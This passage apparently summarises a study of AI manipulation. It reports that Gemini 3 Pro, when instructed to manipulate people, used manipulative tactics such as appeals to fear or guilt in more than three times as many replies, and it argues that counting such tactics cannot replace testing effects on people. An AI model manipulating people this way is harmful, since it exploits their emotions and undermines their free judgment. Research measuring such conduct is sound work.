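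Counting manipulative tactics in a model's replies can't replace testing people. When Gemini 3 Pro was told to manipulate people, the share of its replies containing such tactics more than tripled, but the instruction often made no clear difference to what participants believed or did. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, but this doesn't show that the appeals put them off, because the model may have used them when people were already resisting.
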